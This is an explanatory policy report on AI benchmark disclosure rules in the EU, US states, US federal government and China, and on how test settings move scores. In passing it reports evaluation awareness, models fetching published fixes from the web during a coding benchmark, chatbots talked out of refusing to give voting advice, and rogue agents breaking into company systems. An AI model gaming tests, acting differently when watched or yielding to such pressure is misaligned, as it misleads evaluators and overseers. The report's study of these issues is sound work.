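# AI benchmark disclosure as a regulatory tool: what published results can and cannot show

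## What a benchmark score is and how a disclosure rule would use it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Researchers wrote the early ones for one another, to see whether a new model beat an old one. Developers then began quoting scores when they launched products, and lawmakers have since begun to write benchmarks into law. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the problems in AI testing, names the European Union's AI Act as the most notable case. A benchmark disclosure rule requires developers to report their models' scores, either publicly or to a government body. How useful that is depends on what a score is, who reads it and what they want to conclude from it.

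### From task to score

Every benchmark needs tasks, a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and a harness, which is the software that gives the model the tasks and scores its answers.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In one question, the model must choose the energy gap that would let a physicist clearly distinguish two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state here. Only 10⁻⁴ is larger than that, and *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (2024) lists it as the correct answer. The harness, which is the software that runs the test, adds instructions to the question. In the version in *Towards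 High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the model must think step by step and then finish with a line giving one letter from A to D. The harness compares that letter with the answer key and records a one if they match and a zero if they don't. The score is the average over all the questions.

Only the chosen letter counts toward the score. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) shows two attempts at this item. One system incorrectly chose 10⁻¹¹. The other used temperature, which is irrelevant to the problem, and put the blur at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, ten times what its own formula gives. That error did not affect its score, because 10⁻⁴ was still the only option large enough.

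Agent benchmarks give a model a task to complete instead of a question to answer. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, and its scaffold is the tools and control code that let it do so during a test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an invented example in which an agent must repair code whose login check fails when someone leaves the password field empty. The harness then runs tests that try an empty password and a missing one, and the repaired code must reject both. The harness can also check that the security log recorded a blocked login and have another language model grade the code against a written rubric. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real faults in Python software, relies on tests alone. A repair passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the ones that succeeded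 before still do.

A score from such a test measures the model and the scaffold together. It also depends on how the developer counts repeated tries. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and in all three about 42% of the time. Each of these percentages is a correct figure for the same agent, so a reader can't tell much from a published score without knowing which kind of figure it is.

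Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, such as by rewording unclear instructions or allowing more reasoning before the answer. Without it, evaluators may badly misjudge what a model can do, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

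### Ability, tendency and other kinds of test

GPQA and SWE-bench Verified are capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. A safety benchmark measures how often a model behaves harmfully or refuses to. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) uses one called AIR-Bench for its experiments. AIR-Bench is a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and a model earns full marks for a proper refusal. Such a test is meant to measure propensity, or what a model tends to do, which can easily differ from what it can do. One model may be able to write a computer virus but decline every request for one, while another may agree to write one but produce code that doesn't run.

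Benchmark labels can mislead. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists tests of offensive hacking skill among safety benchmarks. But those tests measure ability, and a high score on them indicates greater risk.

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks. In red teaming, people search for failures in one system and change their attacks as they learn what works. This makes red teaming better than benchmarks at finding worst cases but much worse for comparing models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of rounds all affect what it finds, and that a team which finds nothing hasn't shown that the risk is low. Trials with human users, often called uplift studies, measure whether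 people do a task better with the model than with, for example, an ordinary internet search. Benchmarks don't involve human users, so they can't measure this directly.

### Three uses of a reported score

A regulator's least intrusive use of a score is to pass it on to buyers. A hospital choosing between two models may have no staff who can test them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. NIST hopes better testing will inform what they buy. The hospital mostly needs the scores to rank the models correctly for work like its own. A benchmark can't help with that once it is saturated, meaning that the best models all score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

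A score can also trigger legal duties. The AI Act places its strictest model duties on systemic-risk models, a class of general-purpose models defined partly by whether their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks are among the criteria the European Commission may use to decide which models belong in this class. Such a threshold only requires believing that models above it deserve closer scrutiny, even if some of them aren't dangerous. But it gives developers a reason to want low scores, even though high scores help them advertise their models.

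The most ambitious use of a score is as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Engineers call a structured argument for that conclusion a safety case. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments already base major release decisions partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations. For this use, the score has to provide evidence about failures that may be rare and severe, including some that no test author thought of.

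The same error has different consequences in each use. If poor elicitation makes a model's hacking score too low, a buyer comparing products overlooks a useful one. When the score determines whether a developer crosses a regulatory threshold, the developer escapes duties it should have had. When the score is used as evidence of safety, a dangerous model looks harmless.

### Who sees the result

Developers usually publish their scores in a system card, the document released with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Rivals and people with bad intentions can read it too, so developers leave some information out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons.

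Disclosure to a regulator avoids part of this problem. The EU's Code of Practice is a set of commitments for meeting the AI Act's duties. Developers that sign it give a Model Report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models. Officials can read what the public can't, but the developer is still describing its own work.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that checks a developer's safety and security claims and measures its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing what a system or company is like. They say public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld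 a bad result. A disclosure rule can require developers to report both, but only an auditor, or an official with similar access, can find out whether they did so honestly.

More openness isn't always better, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and the model may then score well by recalling answers. The remedy is a held-out test, whose questions developers never see. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore proposes that companies relying on benchmarks for legal compliance disclose how hard the questions are, when they were last updated and whether anyone has checked for contamination, but be allowed to keep the live questions secret.

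### The chain from score to risk

Imagine that a developer reports a refusal rate of 96% on a safety benchmark, and that a reader would like to conclude that the model poses little danger. The reader has to get through four inferences:

1. from the reported score to the model's true performance on the test;
2. from performance on the test to the ability or tendency that the test names;
3. from that ability or tendency to behaviour in use;
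4. from behaviour in use to risk.

A model's true performance is the score it would average over many similar tests. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST calls a quantity of this kind generalized accuracy and estimates it for 22 models on three benchmarks. The standard error is the typical distance between true performance and a measured score. The 96% is a fair estimate only if the harness works properly, the sample of requests is large enough, and the developer did not pick the best of several runs. The requests must also be new to the model. If they appeared in its training data, the 96% may not carry over to fresh requests of the same kind.

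Inferring a model's tendency from a test requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it is supposed to measure. Perhaps the model refuses because the test's requests contain blunt words like "bomb", and would comply with a politer version. Capability scores have the same problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that an agent's score of 82% on a benchmark doesn't show that it has 82% of the intended capability unless someone shows that the grading rule captures that capability. For example, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, working on a benchmark task about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, and the benchmark counted this as a failure.

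A company that puts a model into a product may add a search tool and its own instructions, and customers may phrase requests in ways the test didn't cover. The benchmark result supports conclusions about behaviour in use only if these changes don't matter or someone has measured their effect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recalls that sellers of legal-research tools advertised that the tools' design prevented invented answers. When researchers tested the tools, they found such errors on more than 17% of queries. A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is a difficulty that doesn't arise when testing bridges or drugs.

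A model's behaviour doesn't determine its risk by itself, because risk also depends on how many people use the model, what its bad answers enable them to do, and what else could prevent harm. A 4% failure rate in a tool for a hundred vetted chemists poses a different risk from the same rate in a free app with a hundred million users. Similarly, Vanschoren notes that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model some way behind the leaders may still be dangerous.

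Reynolds argues that the conclusion doesn't follow just because each of these steps has a good study behind it. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, held that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds adds that the links have to join. Each study must end with the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period that the next one starts with, or someone must supply evidence to connect them. Suppose one study tests a bare model on legal questions, and a law firm separately counts the errors in memos that its lawyers have reviewed. Both studies may be sound, but the firm's study doesn't extend the benchmark result. It may instead make the benchmark unnecessary for that firm.

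*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends first writing down the inference a score is meant to support, then the conditions under which that inference would hold. Few people who quote a score have tried this, and the paper concedes that even writing down the inference can be hard.

### The basic case and the basic doubt

The case for disclosure is mostly practical. Automated tests cost less than trials with human users, and the International Network considers them consistent because evaluators can apply much the same test to many models. Developers already publish scores in their system cards, so a rule would largely standardise what they already do and make it harder to leave out bad results. Bengio and colleagues list performance on internal evaluations among the information that companies often keep to themselves, which leaves policymakers to make decisions without it. *The Benchmark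 Ceiling* calls transparency a weak instrument of governance but a precondition for stronger ones, because researchers and rivals can't challenge a test whose design they have never seen.

Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can show whether a model is safe, and they compare them with crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can conclude that it should withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of what happens in a crash. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone changes the capitalization, and no one can predict which changes will matter. A score can therefore be accurate but provide little information about harm. They argue that regulators should stop treating benchmarks as a sign of safety, require human oversight wherever AI does high-risk work, and settle for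 clear warnings elsewhere.

This seems a strong objection to treating a score as proof of safety, and a much weaker one to the other uses. A buyer comparing two models doesn't need a guarantee, and neither does an official deciding which ten models to examine more closely. But readers of a published score won't always use it for the purpose the regulator intended. A hospital that sees "96% of dangerous requests refused" in a table meant for comparison may well take it as proof that the model is safe.

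## What the law makes developers report

The main EU and American laws on advanced AI models require developers to report what their tests found. They mostly let developers choose the tests, and none names a benchmark that developers must run. China goes further and sets pass marks, although companies write their own test questions. How much a reported result reveals therefore depends on seemingly minor provisions, such as how much detail developers must give about a test and whether anyone outside the government can read what they report.

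### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Every provider must describe the model's design, its training data, the computing power used to train it and its energy use. Providers of systemic-risk models must also describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including their criteria, metrics and how they looked for the model's limitations.

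The Annex lets providers base those results on public test protocols or on other methods. A provider may report a score on GPQA, which outsiders can try to reproduce, or on a private test that no outsider has seen. Article 55 requires evaluation with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't specify any. This latitude is reasonable because a benchmark written into an annex in 2024 would probably be saturated by now. However, it also means that two providers can both comply and still produce documents that nobody can compare.

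Few companies have the fuller duty. The Act presumes that it applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the Code of Practice's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. The Act doesn't require even these companies to publish a score. Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content, but the evaluation results go only to officials.

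### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code expands the Annex's few lines on evaluation into a long list. The Code is optional, and providers may show that they comply in other ways. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks for all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the Model Report must describe the tasks, how the developer ran the test, how it scored the answers and how it elicited the model's abilities. The report must also compare the scores with human baselines, where these exist, and across model versions and test settings. An official should then be able to tell whether a 98% success rate means one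 try or the best of three. The requirement is weaker because the developer is the first to decide which results are relevant.

The developer also has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. If a harness marks 2% of answers wrongly, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including one of the mistakes, and officials would need about 150 samples to have a 95% chance. Even if 10% of answers are wrongly marked, there is about a 59% chance that five samples will include none of them. The AI Office may ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it probably should if it wants to check the marking. The first five are more useful for showing what the test involves, such as whether a "biology" test asks for laboratory planning or textbook facts.

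The Code also sets a standard of rigour for the tests themselves, with three parts:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, and free from flaws of method that could undermine them.
- External validity means that the results are well enough calibrated to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that other people can check or improve on them.

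Internal validity roughly covers the inference from a reported score to true performance, and external validity covers the inference to behaviour in use. The glossary doesn't define construct validity, so a developer could run a large, clean, repeatable test and carefully describe how it differs from real use without showing that it measures the ability in its title. An official could object that such a test isn't a valid proxy for anything, but would have to base that objection on the other definitions.

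Samwald and colleagues give examples of how a developer may demonstrate each quality. For internal validity, these include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, keeping test data out of training, and repeating the test under different conditions. For external validity, a developer might document how the test environment differs from the real one. Because these are only examples, a Model Report without standard errors doesn't automatically breach the Code. The rule on elicitation is firmer and requires developers to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and to test it with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use. All these standards apply to the full risk assessment before a release, but not to the lighter checks that developers run during training.

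Under Measure 7.7, the developer gives the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to contain the evaluation results. Officials may therefore wait about three weeks after a release to see most of the evidence for the developer's conclusion.

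Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to think their justification no longer holds. Grounds for an early update include giving the model new tools, training it further, running it with more computing power, and developments that undermine the external validity of the earlier tests.

The Code lists benchmarks as one possible evaluation method, alongside red teaming, uplift studies and several others, but does not name any specific benchmark. Scores do play a direct role in one exemption. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation, the six-monthly updates and the public summary for that model.

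The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, developers need to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, with material removed to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, which a developer could do in several paragraphs without giving any numbers.

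### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's rules for AI models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). That period ended on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission may now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information.

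Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office used its new power of inquiry to send providers a letter titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the request wasn't very simple. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw the change from the companies' side. He describes the Office as very cooperative before August. In his account, the Office now assumes that providers have already worked out which rules apply to them, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, which covers model evaluation, so these questions presumably touched on test results.

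The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. These could matter as much as the letters, because an employee who ran a test can notice that it is missing from the developer's report, while an official who reads only that report has no obvious way to tell.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the other two state laws. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA, 2025). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

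Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially changed one. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not test results. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card.

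Two words greatly limit that duty. The first is "catastrophic", which covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. A developer can therefore leave out its tests of medical accuracy, racial bias or invented citations, however bad the results.

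The law requires only "summaries" of a large developer's risk assessments and their results. Suppose a developer runs twelve hacking tests and the model does alarmingly well on two of them. A statement that the model remained below the company's own threshold for catastrophic risk would arguably summarise both the assessment and its result. The developer doesn't have to report the scores, the number of tries, the harness or the elicitation methods. The legislature's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but no later provision standardises a test. The law only encourages developers to match or exceed the best practice in their industry.

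The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives the summary some weight. If the developer's internal results showed that the model had crossed the threshold, the statement above would be unlawful, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% would be $300 million.

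SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, which state law exempts from public-records requests. This requirement is the only part of SB 53 that covers test results for unreleased models.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Assembly's bill (2026) repeats California's wording on test results almost exactly.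 Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same list of summaries.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
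| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Test information that large developers publish | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | The same | The same, in machine-readable form |
| State body that receives confidential summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
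| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Names a benchmark | No | No | No |

The differences between the California and New York laws are small but could grow. California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they "approach" matters such as setting and assessing risk thresholds. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same matters, which makes a vague framework harder to defend. More importantly, New York's new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to ask for scores, standard errors or test settings without a new statute, though a developer could dispute how far the power extends.

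Illinois requires developers' summaries to be machine-readable, with the stated aim of making claims about models easier to verify. This would help researchers collect the summaries, but it doesn't supply numbers where a summary has none. A more substantial addition is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer complies with the law, for which the auditor can see unredacted documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties on frameworks and audits start a year after the rest of the law.

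Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the three laws together have created a de facto national standard, because no developer of advanced models will want to avoid all three states. That seems right, but the standard covers only the form of disclosure, so each large developer will publish a similar-looking document about tests that may have little in common.

### The unpublished federal framework

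The federal government, by contrast, wants to see the models itself and has told the public very little about how it tests them. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that, under a presidential order, the government asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release. Taking part is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests concern hacking ability and that the White House completed the framework weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems.

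The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

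By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the records. The government handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus reviewed them and reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that almost everything of substance was blacked out, except the names of two senior officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That was the situation in early November 2026.

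The risks of contamination and misuse justify keeping the hacking tasks secret, and possibly the scores of particular models. They hardly justify hiding the criteria, such as what kinds of ability the government tests and what result would make it ask a company to wait. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that keeping such terms among a few powerful people is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". This secrecy is more worrying if the testers aren't independent. The federal testing centre, CAISSI, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

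The federal framework currently discloses nothing to buyers or citizens. A company can say that the government has tested its model, but outsiders cannot tell what the model had to do or how well it did.

### China's pass marks

China comes closest to prescribing a specific test. Its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a security assessment and an official filing for services offered to the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people. TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, spelled out what the assessment involves, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

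Under TC260-003, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and human reviewers must find at least 90% of the model's answers acceptable. The provider also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a model that refuses everything will fail. The provider submits the results with its filing.

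These are numbers with consequences, which is more than the American state laws require. But because each provider writes its own questions, 95% from one company isn't comparable with 95% from another. The government also decides what counts as failing, and its list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include content it considers subversive.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

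Several American proposals would have come closer to requiring a benchmark table. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in 2023, would have required the Federal Trade Commission to write transparency standards for widely used models. The information the Commission had to consider would have included a model's performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks and its precautions for risky subjects such as medicine and elections. That Congress ended without passing the bill. It would have covered the everyday uses that SB 53 leaves out, and a single agency could have made the figures comparable.

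In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a narrower rule that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card summarising their tests, results and safeguards. The rule would also make it illegal to lie about compliance. SB 53, enacted two months later, has much the same structure. Anthropic was already publishing such documents, so the rule would require little new work from it and would mostly bind competitors that publish less. This probably helps to explain why the proposal requires only summaries, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

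The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has suggested an "AI Model Facts" label, whose name recalls the Nutrition Facts panel on American food. The firm owns stakes in many AI companies, including OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in light rules. A short label is cheap for a start-up to produce and easy for a buyer to read, and it might well be more useful than a 200-page system card for comparing products. But it has no room for the harness, the scaffold or the number of tries.

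In India, a 2026 proposal would set a minimum standard of benchmark disclosure for models built with public money. A government can make disclosure a condition of funding without having a general power to regulate developers, but this approach doesn't reach companies that take no public money.

### Can an American state compel a score?

American disclosure rules face a constitutional obstacle that European ones don't. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them.

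Courts are fairly lenient when a rule makes a business state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The phrase comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose those costs. Courts uphold these rules if they reasonably serve an interest such as preventing deception and don't burden the business unduly. When a rule compels other kinds of speech, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws pass because the state must show that the rule serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

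A California law required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the danger. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the reporting duty probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a contested question and pushed them to restrict lawful speech. The state argued that the reports would stay confidential, but the court replied that compelled speech can be unconstitutional even when only the government hears it. It contrasted the duty with a privacy rule that only requires companies to count and report the requests they receive from users.

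A benchmark score looks more like a factual statement about a product than an opinion. Anyone with the same model, questions and harness can check the claim that "the model refused 4,800 of 5,000 requests under these settings", whereas "the model poses an acceptable risk" is a matter of judgment. On this reasoning, a rule that compels developers to disclose scores is easier to defend in court than one that compels risk assessments, perhaps including the summaries that SB 53 requires.

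The distinction isn't always clear, for two reasons. First, a score can be factual and still controversial, depending on who chose the test. If a state made developers publish a "political bias" score, they could object that it was forcing them to repeat its own view of what bias is. The state could much more easily defend requiring results from a test of whether a model helps users make nerve agents. Second, the risk summaries in SB 53 differ from the reports in *NetChoice*. The summaries concern mass deaths and cyberattacks, while the children's law concerned exposure to lawful content, and developers write them in their own words, using their own thresholds. A court might find these differences decisive, but the result is hard to predict.

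The case law gives a cautious legislature a reason to ask developers for numbers but not for a judgement about risk. That disclosure would be the easiest to defend in court, but readers would have to work out what the numbers imply about risk, which is the part they are least able to do.

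## How test settings and chance move a score

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives the model a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player must discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports both that score and one of 62.7%. Both are genuine results from different test settings. ARC Prize ran the model with two scaffolds. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the adapter. The 99.9% came from a lower reasoning setting.

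The standard scaffold shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it, so neither figure is the model's real score. An official worried about dangerous abilities would want the higher figure. A buyer comparing Astra with a rival should mostly check that both models' scores come from the same scaffold.

### Version, prompt and number of attempts

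A model name can cover variants that perform differently. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41, so a score reported only for "GPT-6.2" would mean little.

The measured effect of a model update can depend on the scaffold used in the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models with three scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, on 45 of the hardest software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The models included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, V4.1-Flash. With the OpenCode scaffold, the old version completed 19 repairs and the new one completed 27 in each of two runs. With mini-SWE-agent, the old version completed 22, and the new one completed 21 in one run and 20 in the other. A developer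 could therefore truthfully report a large improvement or none, depending on which scaffold's results it published.

Even a single version of a model can be run with more or less reasoning. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Whether a model refuses can depend on the prompt. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran before the November midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the report, NPR posed as three invented New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying that the user was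 in a hurry, and within two or three prompts four of the five gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. The test is too small to give a rate, but a safety benchmark that sent only the opening question would have given all five chatbots a perfect score.

The effect of repeated attempts is easier to measure. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models four attempts at each question. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of materials, GPT-5.6-Sol was right on 61% of its attempts but solved 72% of the questions at least once. The higher figure is relevant if the user can recognise a right answer, as a hacker can when an attack works. The lower figure is more relevant for someone like a patient asking about a drug dose, who usually gets one answer and can't check it.

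### Limits and tools

Harnesses cap how long a model may work, and they usually score an unfinished answer as wrong. In Liu and Han's larger set of about 450 repairs, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78% and 79% with two scaffolds but 70% with OpenCode. The lower score coincided with answers that hit the output limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems, reports a smaller case. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem, worth two percentage points, because it kept hitting its output limit, then solved it in a separate run.

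Limits on the length of an attempt probably don't hide much ability in general, because many long attempts would fail anyway. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of 642 coding tasks, the model wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much in the typical failed run as in the typical successful one. But readers can only judge whether a limit affected a particular score if the developer says how many attempts hit it.

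Tools have mixed effects. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web search and once without:

| Agent's model | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GLM did worse with search because it made an early sign error that spread through a set of linked problems, not because searching harmed it. Search matters far more when the answers are online. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from the web in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off web access.

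In robotics tests, the tools a model is given can determine whether it can do a task at all. Anthropic's red team reports that models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. A score for "robot control" therefore needs a description of the controls the model was given.

### How much the scaffold matters

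Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. Their best example is SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The 9.5-point difference is about twice the gap between the best and worst of six leading models tested with the standard scaffold.

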